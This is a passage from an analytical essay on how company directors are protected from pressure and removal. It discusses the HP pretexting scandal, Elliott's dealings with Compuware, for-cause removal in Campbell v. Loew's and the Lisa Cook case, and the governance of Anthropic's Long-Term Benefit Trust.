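Tom Perkins, a venture capitalist, resigned from the board during the same meeting. He later said that he had left in outrage at the investigators' methods, according to Fortune's *HP settles with SEC in dispute arising from leak probe* (2007). According to HP's filing, he resigned because Dunn took the matter to the full board when he believed she had agreed to deal with Keyworth privately. Dunn denied the agreement and said she was following legal advice. The SEC (2007) found that Perkins had objected to the way the findings were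 presented and to the request that Keyworth resign. He asked HP about the methods a month later, so they were probably not his main reason for leaving in May, but his questions helped bring the pretexting to light. The Los Angeles Times (2006) reported that he also complained that someone had hacked his phone records.

HP disclosed the pretexting on 6 September 2006. eWeek's *HP Board Chairman Resigns* reports that Dunn at first planned to give up the chair in January but remain a director, and that Keyworth had already resigned. On 22 September, HP announced that Dunn would leave immediately and Hurd would replace her as chair, according to JURIST's *HP braces for 'pretexting' hearing after board chair resigns* (2006). Three directors had left in about four months, and shareholders had not voted on any of the departures.

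Six days later, ten witnesses at the House hearing refused to answer questions, citing their right not to incriminate themselves. One was Ann Baskins, who had resigned as HP's general counsel that morning. EBSCO's *Newsweek Reveals That Hewlett-Packard Spied on Its Own Board* notes that the affair led to a criminal case in California and to federal charges. California charged Dunn, Hunsaker and three outside investigators with felonies in October 2006. The following March, a judge dismissed the case against Dunn and allowed Hunsaker and two of the investigators to clear their charges through community service. The third investigator, Bryan Wagner, pleaded guilty in federal court. Congress passed a law that explicitly made pretexting for phone records a federal crime.

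Keyworth had leaked, as his colleagues alleged, and they were entitled to want him gone. That doesn't excuse HP's method of identifying him, which exposed the private calls of several directors who had leaked nothing.

### The folders at Compuware

In December 2012 Elliott Management, a hedge fund founded by Paul Singer, offered $11 a share for Compuware, or $2.3 billion in all (Elliott Management, *Elliott Offers To Acquire Compuware For $11.00 Per Share In Cash*, 2012). The board rejected the price as too low. Elliott also complained that many directors had served too long, that some were too close to the company's co-founder, Peter Karmanos, and that too few knew the software industry. Karmanos suggested a staggered board, but the other directors were unenthusiastic, according to a Detroit Free Press report republished by Miller Law (2015), the firm that represented Karmanos.

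In September 2013, three Compuware directors, Gurminder Bedi, Fritz Henderson and William Grabe, met Jesse Cohn of Elliott Management in New York. According to *Inside Elliott Management* (Wieczner, 2017), Grabe later testified in an arbitration that Cohn had brought folders of information about individual directors and mentioned a member of one director's family. Grabe thought the aim was to make a director decide that "life is too short" and give up. Bob Paul, the chief executive, testified that Cohn had made a "veiled threat" on the phone by mentioning a little-known detail of his private life.

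A person close to Elliott gave Wieczner a different account of the meeting, saying that the performance was meant to be "sort of funny, but sort of brutal" and that it catalogued the directors' conflicts of interest. After the article appeared, Elliott wrote to Fortune that the fund had always behaved ethically in such disputes and accused its adversaries of promoting false allegations. It specifically denied sending people to contact executives' children.

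Nobody quoted in these accounts denies that Cohn had a folder. The dispute is over what was in it and what he meant by it. It would be fair to show a board a list of conflicts of interest, even rudely, but very hard to justify showing it information about a director's family.

It is also uncertain whether the meeting changed anything. A person who was there told Wieczner that the folder was unmistakably a threat but had no influence on the board's decisions. In DBusiness' *Robbing Peter to Pay Paul*, Karmanos says two of the directors came back wanting to double the number of seats they would give Elliott. He had left the board by then and had a grievance, because the directors ended his consulting contract that same month after he publicly insulted them and Elliott.

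In November 2013, two directors who had not been at the meeting retired. Compuware settled with Elliott in January 2014. The company's filing on the agreement shows that four of its 11 board nominees had joined or been proposed after discussions with Elliott. Under the agreement, Elliott promised not to run a proxy contest or seek any director's removal. Henderson and Grabe stayed on the board and joined a new committee on raising the company's value. Activist campaigns often end this way without such threats, so the settlement is weak evidence that the alleged threat worked.

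Compuware agreed in 2014 to sell itself to Thoma Bravo, a private equity firm. Karmanos and his children then sued, alleging that Elliott and Thoma Bravo had worked together to push the price down. In *Peter Karmanos Jr v. Gurminder S Bedi* (2018), the Michigan Court of Appeals upheld the dismissal because the family had no standing and an earlier settlement barred the claims. The judges recorded the story of the folders as an allegation and did not decide whether it was true. Elliott's lawyers at Paul, Weiss add in *Appellate Court Affirms Dismissal of Suit Against Elliott Associates Challenging Compuware Merger* that the trial court had found the allegations against the fund conclusory and inadequately pleaded. In *Murphy v. Inman* (Justia), the Michigan Supreme Court has since allowed shareholders to sue directors directly over a cash merger. That weakens the ruling on standing, but the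 earlier settlement would still bar the family's claims.

### Legal costs, liability and insurance

Staggered terms would not have stopped anyone from obtaining HP directors' phone records or compiling a folder on Compuware directors. Some other protections belong to directors personally and can continue after they leave the board.

Section 145 of Delaware's corporation law lets a company pay a director's legal bills and any judgment or settlement when an outsider sues, provided the director acted in good faith and reasonably believed the conduct was not against the company's interests. When the company itself sues, or a shareholder sues on its behalf, the company can generally pay only the director's expenses, since otherwise it would be paying damages to itself.

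Delaware courts define success generously when deciding whether a company must reimburse a director's legal costs. In *Merritt-Chapman & Scott v. Wolfson* (1974), a judge treated any result of a criminal charge other than conviction as a success. On that reading, HP would have owed Dunn the cost of defending the charges that the California judge dismissed. But reimbursement comes only after the case ends, so a director under pressure also needs the company to promise to pay the bills as they come in. The company can choose whether to make this promise, and in return the director agrees to repay the money if he or she turns out not to qualify.

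Section 145 covers lawsuits, prosecutions and official investigations, including threatened ones. It does not cover lost work or a damaged reputation, and it does not require a company to pay for a director's own inquiries. It was therefore more useful to Dunn, who had started HP's investigation, than to Perkins, who consulted a lawyer about what the investigators had done to him.

Under section 102(b)(7), a Delaware company's charter can also free directors from paying damages to the company or its shareholders for carelessness, but not for disloyalty, bad faith, knowing violations of the law or improper personal gain. Such a provision does not protect directors from prosecutors, regulators or outsiders, such as the reporters whose records HP's investigators took.

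Compuware was incorporated in Michigan, which has similar rules on costs and liability. Its directors turned down $11 a share and less than two years later accepted $10.25 plus compensation for a division the company was spinning off. Shareholders could easily call that careless, and some sued. A limit on damages lets directors judge an offer without risking their savings, but it would not have eased a director's fear of being embarrassed by the folders.

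Directors' insurance matters most when the company cannot or will not pay, perhaps because it is insolvent or the director's opponents now run it. The Side A part of a typical policy then pays the director directly. It can also cover settlements that section 145 does not let the company pay. Insurers usually refuse to cover fraud once a court has made a final finding of it. Many policies also exclude lawsuits between a company and its directors, which is a serious gap in a boardroom fight.

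Most directors' liability policies cover only claims made while the policy is in force, so a director who leaves needs cover that continues for several years. Karmanos sued Compuware's former directors ten months after Thoma Bravo took over. Without continuing cover, they would have had to rely on a company that Thoma Bravo now owned. Insurance would have been little use to the HP directors whose calls investigators traced, because they had lost their privacy and nobody was suing them over it.

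### A lawyer for the directors

Directors can easily forget that a company's lawyer works for the company. Perkins took his questions about the investigation to Larry Sonsini, HP's outside lawyer. Sonsini consulted Baskins, whose department had run the second investigation, and replied in June 2006 that the investigation was "well done and within legal limits". By late August he was telling the board that pretexting was "not generally unlawful" but that he could not confirm the investigators had stayed within the law. At the hearing in September he called such methods "plainly wrong".

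Sonsini's firm had no part in designing the investigation, and he told the committee he hadn't known about it at the time. But before the board confronted Keyworth, a lawyer who represented only the independent directors could have asked how the investigators got the phone records. Dunn had recommended hiring an outside firm for the second investigation, but she said Baskins felt strongly that Hunsaker, who reported to Baskins, should do it.

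Karmanos had a similar problem at Compuware. Dan Follis, the general counsel, had also done personal legal work for Karmanos and his wife for years. When the board ended Karmanos's contract, Karmanos had only days to cash in stock options worth $4.1 million, and he missed the deadline. Follis had told a colleague that the company had no duty to contact Karmanos about it. Follis later testified that he should have told Karmanos to find another lawyer. An arbitrator awarded Karmanos $16.5 million. A director who confides in the company's lawyer takes the same risk, although Karmanos was no longer a director at the time.

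The right to a separate lawyer is useful in a crisis only if it is already in writing, the company has to pay, and management cannot refuse. The three new directors at Airgas had to ask their board for lawyers and got them within days. A director may not have that long if a company lawyer tells her she must resign immediately, as happened to Toner at OpenAI.

One lawyer cannot represent all the independent directors once they turn on each other, so Keyworth and Dunn would each have needed their own. A lawyer also cannot stop a determined opponent from publishing something embarrassing. At Compuware, though, a lawyer in the room could have kept a record of what Cohn said and advised the directors whether it amounted to an unlawful threat.

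### The right to answer

Directors who leave a listed American company already have a limited right of reply. If a director resigns over a disagreement about the company's operations, policies or practices, the company must publicly describe the disagreement and must also file any letter the director writes in response. When Perkins left, HP reported only that he had resigned. It argued that he had given no written reason and had confirmed at the time that he had no such disagreement. The SEC rejected that argument in May 2007, and HP, without admitting or denying the findings, accepted an order to obey the disclosure rules. The order came too late to help Perkins much, and investors had already waited more than three months to learn why he left.

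The disclosure rule does not help a director who wants to stay, or one at an unlisted company. A company could help these directors by agreeing in advance that they may answer a specific public accusation, using confidential board information where necessary. A lawyer would first have to check the reply quickly for trade secrets and the names of people who had spoken in confidence. Such an agreement would not allow leaks like Keyworth's, and it would not have let OpenAI's directors name the executives who had complained to them about Altman.

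At Compuware, permitting directors to speak publicly might have weakened the alleged threat. A fund takes a greater risk by bringing a folder to a meeting if it expects the directors to describe that meeting in public. Speaking would also have had a drawback for the directors, because it would have made people curious about the folder's contents. Their account became public in 2015 only because Compuware challenged Karmanos's award in court, which opened the arbitration records.

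Agreeing on the procedure beforehand also protects directors from acting in anger. In 2017 Elliott was campaigning to remove Klaus Kleinfeld, the chief executive of the aerospace manufacturer Arconic. People around Kleinfeld believed that the fund had sent private investigators to ask about him, and Elliott declined to comment on its use of investigators. Kleinfeld wrote to Singer on his own stationery, hinting at embarrassing stories about Singer. Elliott's general counsel complained to the board of possible intimidation, and in less than a week the board forced Kleinfeld to resign.

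A director can also sue for defamation, but American law makes it hard for well-known people to win. Under *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) and later cases, a public figure must prove with clear and convincing evidence that the speaker knew a damaging statement was false or had serious doubts about it. Courts can apply that standard to an otherwise private person who has taken a prominent part in a public controversy, which could include a director in a well-publicised boardroom fight. True statements are not defamatory, so a defamation claim does not help against genuine phone records or a threat to publish embarrassing facts. If a leak is anonymous, the director must first find out whom to sue. A lawsuit also lets the other side demand private documents, and it is too slow to save a board seat. Anuradha Mittal sued Unilever for defamation three months after she lost her place on the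 Ben & Jerry's board.

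## What counts as cause for removing a director

If shareholders can remove a director only for cause, opponents need an accusation as well as votes. The two sides then argue about whether the accusation is true and serious enough, and who should decide. Delaware's corporation statute lets shareholders remove directors only for cause at most companies with staggered boards, but it does not define cause, so lawyers rely on court decisions. The leading decision, from 1957, concerns a fight for control of a film company.

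A recent dispute over Lisa Cook, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, also depended on the meaning of "for cause". Cook holds a public office under federal law, so court decisions about her don't bind companies. Her case is useful only as an example of how a for-cause rule works when somebody powerful publicly accuses an official and demands her resignation.

### The charges at Loew's

In February 1957 two factions agreed to share the board of Loew's, the parent company of the MGM film studio. Joseph Vogel, the president, led one and Joseph Tomlinson led the other. Each side nominated six directors, and those twelve nominated a neutral thirteenth. In July the neutral director, two of Vogel's directors and one of Tomlinson's resigned. That left Tomlinson with five directors to Vogel's four, but the board needed seven present to act, and Vogel's side stayed away.

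Vogel called a special shareholder meeting to fill the vacancies, enlarge the board from 13 seats to 19, and remove Tomlinson and an ally, Stanley Meyer. Ralph Campbell, a shareholder, sued to stop him. Chancellor Collins Seitz of the Delaware Court of Chancery decided the case, *Campbell v. Loew's, Incorporated* (1957), less than four weeks before the meeting.

Seitz first had to decide whether shareholders could remove a director mid-term, because Delaware's statute did not yet mention such removals. He held that they could do so for cause. Otherwise, he reasoned, a director who embezzled the company's money or passed its trade secrets to a competitor could stay on the board.

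In a letter to shareholders, Vogel accused the two directors of failing to cooperate with his plan to rebuild the company and of wanting to take control of it. Seitz held that neither charge amounted to cause, because seeking control was "a perfectly legitimate objective" and directors do not have to cooperate with the president.

Seitz did accept as cause a charge that the two directors had carried out a "planned scheme of harassment". According to Vogel, they had moved into the company's building with lawyers and accountants, demanded records up to 20 years old and been rude to staff. Tomlinson had also sent the other directors daily letters full of serious accusations. Seitz said that directors may examine the books and ask questions, but that their demands can become "deliberately obstructive" and a real burden on the company. He expressed no opinion on whether Vogel's account was true.

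The first part of this ruling helps dissenters. Sam Altman's complaint about Helen Toner's research paper, for example, looks more like a complaint about cooperation than an allegation of serious misconduct. The harassment charge is more worrying for a director responsible for checking safety. Such a director might reasonably ask for years of test results, bring in outside experts and write alarmed letters to colleagues, and a hostile chief executive could describe this much as Vogel described Tomlinson's conduct. The two cases differ in the director's purpose and in how much of a burden the conduct imposes, but people who dislike the director will judge both harshly.

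### Hearing both sides before the vote

Seitz required "specific charges, adequate notice and full opportunity of meeting the accusation", a standard he took from a New York case. He did not expect shareholders to run a trial, and he thought Vogel's letter gave the two directors enough notice of the charges.

The accused directors had not had a fair chance to answer, though. Vogel's side controlled the company's offices and refused to give Tomlinson's side the list of about 26,000 shareholders, offering only to mail any material that Tomlinson's side supplied. Shareholders had already received Vogel's accusations together with a form authorising him to vote their shares for removal. The accused directors could have written later to ask shareholders to change their votes, but by then many would have voted after hearing only one side.

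Seitz ruled that an accused director's defence must reach shareholders before or with the first request for their votes, and that the company must pay for it. He applied a stricter standard than in an ordinary proxy contest, partly because each director has "a somewhat independent status" during the term. He barred the company from counting any votes Vogel had collected for the two removals.

Seitz was willing to rule before the meeting because shareholders might otherwise remove a director unlawfully and elect a successor, who could then take part in important decisions before a court reversed the removal. He would not usually have ruled so early on the evidence itself, because he thought courts could examine it afterwards.

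Vogel could still win control without removing anyone. Seitz let the rest of the meeting go ahead, provided that Tomlinson's side received the shareholder list and had time to campaign. If shareholders agreed to enlarge the board, ten of its 19 seats would be open. Vogel already had four directors, so winning six of those seats would give him a majority that could outvote Tomlinson and Meyer, even though they kept their seats.

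The *Essential Enterprises* ruling, which the Airgas decision relied on, established that a bylaw cannot remove the requirement of cause when the charter staggers the board. The legislature has since allowed the Court of Chancery to remove a director itself, but only after a felony conviction or an earlier finding that the director breached the duty of loyalty. Morris James' *Court Of Chancery Discusses Director Removal Statute* reports that in *Shocking Technologies v. Michael* (2012), the court seriously doubted it could act without such a conviction or finding. A judge therefore needs much firmer proof than shareholders, who can vote on a charge that no court has examined.

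### The accusation against Lisa Cook

The President appoints the Federal Reserve's seven governors, with the Senate's approval, to staggered 14-year terms. Under the Federal Reserve Act, a governor serves the full term "unless sooner removed for cause by the President". Congress did not define cause here either. Cook joined the board in 2022, and her current term runs until 2038.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026) describes President Donald Trump's attempt to fire Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor. On 20 August 2025 William Pulte, who ran the federal housing finance regulator, posted a letter online accusing Cook of mortgage fraud. He wrote that in 2021 she had appeared to claim two homes as her main residence at the same time to get better loan terms. Less than half an hour later, Trump posted "Cook must resign, now!!!" He told reporters two days later that he would fire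 her if she didn't, and on 25 August he sent her a letter of dismissal. No president had previously tried to fire a governor in the Federal Reserve's 111-year history.

Trump wrote that he had "reason to believe" Cook "may have made false statements", and he called her conduct "deceitful and potentially criminal", and at the least grossly negligent. Cook denies fraud and has argued that Trump really wants to force the central bank to lower borrowing costs. If she had resigned, as he first demanded, nobody would have had to decide what counted as cause, but she sued within days.

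On 9 September, in *Cook v. Trump*, the federal trial court in Washington ordered that Cook stay in office for the time being. The judge held that cause covers only what an official does in office, so mortgages from 2021 could not count. The judge also held that the Constitution entitled Cook to notice and a hearing before her removal. Six days later an appeals court voted two to one not to suspend the order. The two judges in the majority relied only on the lack of a hearing. The dissenting judge thought that cause required only some concern about a person's conduct, ability, fitness or competence, and that Trump had plainly shown one.

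### What the Supreme Court decided

The Supreme Court heard the case in January 2026 and ruled for Cook on 29 June, by five votes to four. The government argued that courts could not review the President's view of cause at all. Chief Justice John Roberts replied for the majority that an unenforceable rule would in effect let the President fire governors at will.

The majority rejected the government's definition of cause, which would have let any concern about a governor's integrity count, and Cook's, which would have covered only ineligibility for the office, inefficiency, neglect of duty and malfeasance. Roberts called for a "substantial threshold" that depends on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. He asked whether the accusation shows that someone is unfit for the job, or whether the President just wants "a 'more congenial' replacement".

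Roberts also explained why a weak rule does damage even if no one uses it. If any alleged misstep could end a governor's career, knowing this would "weigh on him as he decided what to say and how to vote". The same applies to company directors. A director who fears an investigation of their old mortgage papers may vote more cautiously even if no one has threatened them.

The Court decided the case on procedure. Two of its decisions from the early 1900s require notice and a hearing before the removal of an official who has a fixed term and cannot be removed at will. The government claimed that Trump's post had given Cook both. Roberts answered that she was entitled at minimum to an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for responding. She had no right to a trial or a meeting with the President, and a written exchange would have been enough.

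Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting, thought that apparent mortgage fraud was cause for removal, that the Act required no hearing, and that the Constitution lets the President remove executive officers at will. His objection about accountability has some force, because the board oversees banks and a governor who had lied to one to get a cheaper loan would seem a poor choice to supervise them. Nobody has yet established that Cook did so. The other three dissenters mainly objected that the majority had said too much too early in the case.

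The Court ruled the opposite way for most other agencies on the same day. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, it held that the President can remove leaders of the Federal Trade Commission at will, despite a statute protecting them. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes the Federal Reserve as the only exception so far. That part of the law concerns the President's constitutional powers and has no counterpart in a company.

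### A second attempt

The decision left Trump free to try again with better procedure, as Axios' *2 Supreme Court rulings treat the Fed as an exception* (2026) noted. By early August the White House had demanded that Cook respond to the allegations, according to ABC News' *Trump moving forward with attempt to fire Lisa Cook after Supreme Court* (2026). In October Trump set up a committee to question her and recommend whether there is cause to fire her. Its members are Kevin Hassett, his chief economic adviser; Andrea Lucas, whom he appointed to lead the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission; and Keith Sonderling, his choice for labour secretary.

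Cook's lawyer wrote in November that Cook would not attend the hearing and called the committee "a façade designed to obscure a predetermined decision", according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). The White House had already warned that the committee might hold her absence against her. The hearing is now set for 14 December, according to Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’ in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026). Raw Story's *Trump sics ‘committee of inquiry’ on Lisa Cook after Supreme Court blocks* (2026) reports that both sides have asked the trial judge to pause the lawsuit.

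Cook won the right to answer the charges, but the Supreme Court did not specify who should conduct the hearing. That omission matters because the three people who would hear her answer owe their positions to her accuser. Her refusal is understandable but risky, because a judge may later ask why she turned down the opportunity she had sued for. The existing court order covers only the August 2025 dismissal, so if Trump fires her again, she will have to ask a court for a new order.

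### The two cases compared

| | Loew's directors | Lisa Cook |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct before the term | The question did not arise, since every charge concerned their time on the board | The trial court excluded it; the Supreme Court did not settle the point |
| Standard of proof | None stated; shareholders vote, and a court can examine the evidence later | None stated; the President decides, and courts can review the decision |
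| Right to a hearing | A written defence to shareholders, before or with the first request for votes | An explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline |
| In office meanwhile | Yes, because the court blocked the removal votes in advance | Yes, because a court ordered it |

In both cases the judges enforced fair procedure and avoided deciding whether the accusation was true. That is normal early in a lawsuit, but it means a for-cause rule is more likely to give an accused person time than a ruling on the accusation. In both cases the accused also kept their seats only because somebody went to court quickly. At Loew's an ordinary shareholder could bring the case, but the Ben & Jerry's directors lost most of their lawsuit because their agreement gave them no right to sue on the company's behalf. A charter should therefore state that an accused director can personally challenge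 a removal.

### Wording a for-cause clause

A company that wants a for-cause rule to protect its directors has to answer in its charter the questions these judges left open. One option, though each part of it has drawbacks, is to define cause as a felony, fraud against the company or a knowing breach of the duty of loyalty, committed during the director's term and either admitted by the director or found by a court.

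Limiting cause to conduct during the term stops opponents from searching through a director's past. It would also have protected Lawrence Summers, whose emails with Jeffrey Epstein ended years before he joined OpenAI's board. A compromise is to count earlier conduct only if the director concealed it when the people making the appointment asked about it. They would then need to ask specific questions in writing and keep the answers.

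Deciding what proof to require is harder. If a criminal charge were enough, Patricia Dunn of HP could have lost her seat, had she still been on the board, over charges that a judge dismissed five months later. If only a court's finding counted, George Keyworth could have stayed for years after telling his colleagues that he was the leaker. Accepting an admission as proof would cover Keyworth's case, but it would also give future leakers a reason not to confess. A company could instead rely on the findings of an outside investigator chosen by neither the accuser nor the accused, which would be quicker than waiting for a court.

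Because of the harassment charge at Loew's, an AI company's charter should also list actions that are never cause for removal by themselves. The list should include votes, requests for safety information, reports to regulators and published opinions that reveal no secrets. A director might abuse this protection by overwhelming the staff with requests, so the charter could let an arbitrator limit the requests without ending the director's term.

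The charter can borrow Seitz's rule for the hearing, so that the director's defence reaches voters no later than the accusation, at the company's expense. It should also give the director a fixed period to prepare (such as 30 days), access to the evidence and payment for their own lawyer. If the voters are the members of a trust or foundation rather than thousands of shareholders, the director can answer them in person. When those members are also the accusers, as in Cook's case, somebody independent should at least establish the facts before the vote.

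The charter must also specify whether an accused director can keep voting. If the board is about to decide whether to release a model, suspending one director for a month could change the result just as removal would. It is safer to let the director vote on everything except the accusation itself. An exception makes sense for someone credibly accused of passing secrets to a competitor, who could do serious harm by continuing to see confidential papers.

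Delaware law may limit how narrowly a company can define cause. Seitz did not decide whether shareholders could give up their power to remove a director for cause, and in 2015 the same court struck down VAALCO's rule that directors could be removed only for cause, because the company had no staggered board. A judge might therefore refuse to enforce a definition so narrow that an obvious embezzler stays on the board until a criminal trial ends. Courts are less likely to reject rules about notice and hearings, because these regulate how shareholders use their power without taking it away.

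A for-cause rule also protects directors less when their terms are short. More than 15 months after Trump first tried to fire Cook, no court has decided whether she committed fraud, but her term has about 11 years left. A director elected for three years has 18 months left on average, so an opponent who cannot prove the charge can often wait for the term to end and replace the director.

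## How Anthropic's outside trust protects directors, and who can overrule it

Anthropic protects most of its directors by keeping investors from voting on them. An outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects four of the seven directors. Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq in November 2026, but even someone who bought every share on offer could not vote on those four.

The trustees serve only one-year terms, though, and Anthropic's founders control the other three board seats. There has also always been some way to overrule the trust, and the listing changed who can use it.

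### The share that elects a majority

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it explained that ordinary company law makes directors answer only to shareholders. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation let its directors weigh the public interest, but nobody outside the company could hold them to it. The trust was meant to be "a different kind of stockholder" that could hold directors to that public interest.

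The trust's power comes from a special class of stock called Class T. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), Class T let the trustees elect a gradually increasing number of directors. Anthropic promised that this number would become a majority within four years. The trust has had the right to elect four of the seven directors since February 2026, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). It now holds a single Class T share, which has no claim on profits and no expiry date.

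Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, gives the trust general authority to elect and remove these directors. Under Delaware law, no other shareholder can then remove them without cause. An investor who dislikes a safety decision therefore can't oust a trust-appointed director the way Politan ousted directors at Masimo.

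That legal protection does not cover removal for cause. Unless the charter provides otherwise, the shareholders as a whole could vote to remove a director over an accusation serious enough to count as cause, and Anthropic's founders hold 50.1 percent of the general vote. The charter's definition of cause would then matter to any director in one of the trust's seats.

Under the registration statement, the trustees have no authority over Anthropic's daily management or strategy, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. They influence decisions mainly by choosing directors and giving advice, and Anthropic must also notify them before certain major actions.

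One kind of safety decision goes directly to the trustees. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether the company has assessed a model's risks well enough. But if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' systems already pose much the same danger, both the board and the trust must approve the risk report, according to Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*.

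### A majority with an empty chair

*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), published under a pseudonym three weeks before the filing, listed who held each board seat. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, and Yasmin Razavi, an investor representative, each held a seat. The trust's directors were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis. The trust's fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May.

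For about five months, the trust was entitled to a majority of the board, but its directors were only three of the six in office. Under the charter in force at the time, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie if he had no conflict of interest in the vote. He would normally have made the decision if the board had split three to three over delaying a model.

Nothing suggests that anyone pushed Kreps out to bring this about, but the episode shows how much one resignation can change on a board of seven. The trust can refill a seat at any time, and opponents can't stop it from choosing someone with the same views, but that helps only if the trust acts quickly. A charter could cover the gap by letting the trust name a temporary director, or by suspending the chief executive's casting vote while one of the trust's seats is vacant.

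### Five trustees on one-year terms

The trust has five seats. Existing trustees fill them by majority vote after notifying the board's nominating and governance committee in advance. Terms last one year, with no limit on renewals. When Anthropic announced Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's appointment as a trustee, it said the trustees choose new members in consultation with the company.

Notice gives management a chance to object before an appointment, though not to veto it. Nasdaq normally expects a company to have an independent nominating committee, but it exempts companies in which one party controls the board, and the trust's power puts Anthropic in that group. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. The exemption has therefore let one of the company's top managers hear about the trust's appointments in advance.

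Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Of those five, only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, was still a trustee by October 2026. Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, Kanika Bahl of Evidence Action, Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures US and Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center had left. Christiano has since joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Cuéllar, who became a trustee later, had also left.

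*Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists Shah's fellow trustees in October as Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was vacant. Anthropic (2026) announced Bernanke's appointment in July, and Stubbs joined in October, less than a week before the filing.

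At least nine people have therefore held the five places in a little over three years. This turnover is not evidence of pressure, since most trustees have demanding jobs elsewhere and a one-year term gives them a natural point to leave. But it meant that half of the trustees in office at the listing had served for less than six months, so they would have had little time to learn how the company works before having to judge whether its directors were doing their jobs.

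Trustees hold no Anthropic shares, so they have no money at stake in a release or a delay. But Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body" (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). The changes in membership partly support his view. Christiano had spent his career on AI safety, and none of the four trustees in October had a comparable background, although Fontaine and Stubbs both know national security well.

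### The founders' half of the vote

Just before the listing, Anthropic created another special share, called Class F, and issued it to a company owned by its seven co-founders. This share carries 50.1 percent of the vote on matters that go to shareholders generally. The ordinary Class A shares, including all those sold to the public, together carry the remaining 49.9 percent. Issuing more stock does not reduce the founders' percentage of the vote.

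In the general vote, shareholders elect the three directors whom the trust does not choose. In 2023 Anthropic created a board seat for its later investors so that their views would be "directly represented on the board into the future". After the listing, the founders' share is enough to decide who fills all three seats. The registration statement warns that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote.

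An ordinary proxy contest is pointless while the founders agree with one another, because a challenger who won every Class A vote would still lose by 50.1 to 49.9. If most of the founders can't agree on how to cast the Class F vote, it generally follows the split among Class A votes, so the other shareholders would in effect decide. A campaign against one of the founders' three directors would therefore have to divide the founders first.

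The founders' share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained at the company for 90 days. Anthropic's board would then divide into three classes with three-year terms. Investors could begin to win seats in the general vote, but no more than three of the seven seats as long as the trust kept its share. These staggered terms would also make trust-appointed directors somewhat safer from the trust, because they would no longer need its support every year. Under Delaware's default rule, members of a staggered board can lose their seats early only for cause, so the charter would have to state clearly whether the trust can still remove its own directors without cause.

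The founders' ordinary shares matter too. Lichtenberg puts their holdings at about 240 million Class A shares each, or 1.68 billion in total. He also reports that Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5 percent of the company, into a public benefit fund. That implies roughly 17 billion shares overall, of which the founders own about a tenth. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their stake, but giving away shares does not always mean giving up the votes. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, notes that Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities.

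The founders' 50.1 percent share lets them win almost any general shareholder vote, but it does not let them choose a majority of the board, where they have only three of the seven directors. Adding the share to the trust's power would be a mistake because the two apply to different votes.

### One seat and an employee vote

Anthropic's employees other than the founders receive a third special class of stock, Class E. It has no economic value and carries votes only on "certain limited matters".

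One of those matters appears to be a board seat. Sharma and Zinner both note that one of the trust's four seats has an additional approval requirement. Under this requirement, according to reports, a board committee can put the choice of one designated director, or that director's removal without cause, to an employee vote. If the committee doesn't act, the trust decides as usual.

A staff vote could protect the designated director. If the trustees gave in to pressure to remove a director who kept asking awkward questions about a model, employees who understood the questions could refuse to approve the removal, and the director would stay on the board. No director at OpenAI or Ben & Jerry's had comparable protection.

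A staff vote could also work against the trust. Anthropic's employees hold valuable shares, as OpenAI's did when they turned against the directors in 2023. If the trust wanted to appoint somebody known for caution, a hostile staff vote could keep that person out. If the fourth seat then stayed empty or went to someone friendlier to the staff, the trust would have only three directors of its own and no majority in practice.

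Who sits on the committee that decides whether to hold the vote matters a great deal. A committee of independent directors might rarely hold one. A committee that included managers could hold a vote only when it expected staff to side with management, and otherwise leave the decision with the trust.

### From 75 to 85 percent

Anthropic called the trust an experiment and, from the start, included a shareholder override so that it could be corrected. It expected most changes to be agreed between the trustees and either the board or the other stockholders. But "failsafe" provisions also let a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority was to rise as the trust gained board seats, because by then the stakes would be higher and Anthropic would have learned more about how well the trust worked.

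The override threshold is usually given as 75 percent in 2023 and 85 percent by 2025. But according to an automated fact-check on the reference site Longterm Wiki, 75 percent applied to one of two alternative routes before November 2024. By the same account, the general threshold then rose to 85 percent, and the alternative route required, among other things, approval from the holders of 75 percent of the founders' voting common stock.

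That alternative would have been hard for a divided group of founders to use. If the seven had equal holdings, five of them would have had 71.4 percent, which is not enough, so any two could have blocked it.

By September 2026, the charter contained no way for shareholders to override the trust. It allowed the trust's special stock to become ordinary stock only with the trust's consent and large majorities of several other classes. The writer known as loops concluded that any override must be in the trust agreement, the separate document that governs the trustees, which Anthropic had not yet published. The agreement became public with the October filing.

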